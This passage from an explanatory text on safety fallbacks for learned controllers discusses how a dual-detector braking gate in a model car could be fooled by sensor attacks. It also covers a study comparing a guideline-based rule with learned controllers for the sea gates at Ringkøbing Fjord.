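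An attacker could force a needless stop by deceiving only the geometric detector, because the gate brakes when that detector reports an obstacle that the learned one does not. To make the car hit a real obstacle, an attacker would generally have to hide it from both detectors. That is harder if they use different sensors, but a single attack might succeed if both use the same LiDAR. Lane detection is another target, since a false lane marking could make an obstacle appear to be in a neighboring lane. Learned detectors can be fragile, and Synergistic Simplex cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a network's output.

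A forced stop may be less dangerous than a missed obstacle, but it can still cause harm on a fast road. A less sensitive gate would cause fewer needless stops but would be more likely to miss real obstacles.

### A sea gate with an unreliable baseline

An example from outside driving shows that a simple, hand-written rule is not necessarily a safe fallback. At Ringkøbing Fjord, on the west coast of Denmark, human operators open and close 14 gates to the North Sea to keep the water between 0 and 25 cm above a reference level. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the gates in simulation and compared them with a baseline rule based on the coastal authority's guidelines. The rule was not used as a fallback.

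| Three-day scenario | Time within limits, baseline | Time within limits, learned | Lowest and highest level, baseline (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tides | 63.2% | 100% | −0.1 and 7.3 |
| Low sea | 82.0% | 100% | −0.2 and 14.7 |
| High sea | 76.9% | 100% | 5.5 and 27.0 |

The percentages make the baseline look worse than it was. In the normal scenario, it was outside the limits more than a third of the time, but never by more than a millimeter. The largest breach, in the high-sea scenario, was 2 cm.

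That breach has the same cause as the overheating in the temperature example. The baseline reacts only to current conditions, and it lets seawater in until the fjord reaches 25 cm. If the sea then stays higher than the fjord, no gate setting can lower the level, and streams raise it by an average of about 1.8 cm a day. A level just below 25 cm is therefore within the limit but may already be bound to exceed it. A safe rule would have to drain the fjord before the sea rises, which requires a forecast.

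The learned controllers had such a forecast, and during training its predicted sea level was always within half a centimeter of the true one. The model also assumes that the fjord's surface is flat, although strong wind can make readings at different places differ by 70 cm. The perfect scores may therefore not carry over to the real fjord. A designer who wanted to use the baseline as a fallback would have the same problem as the builders of the model car, whose fallback left the track when it drove alone.
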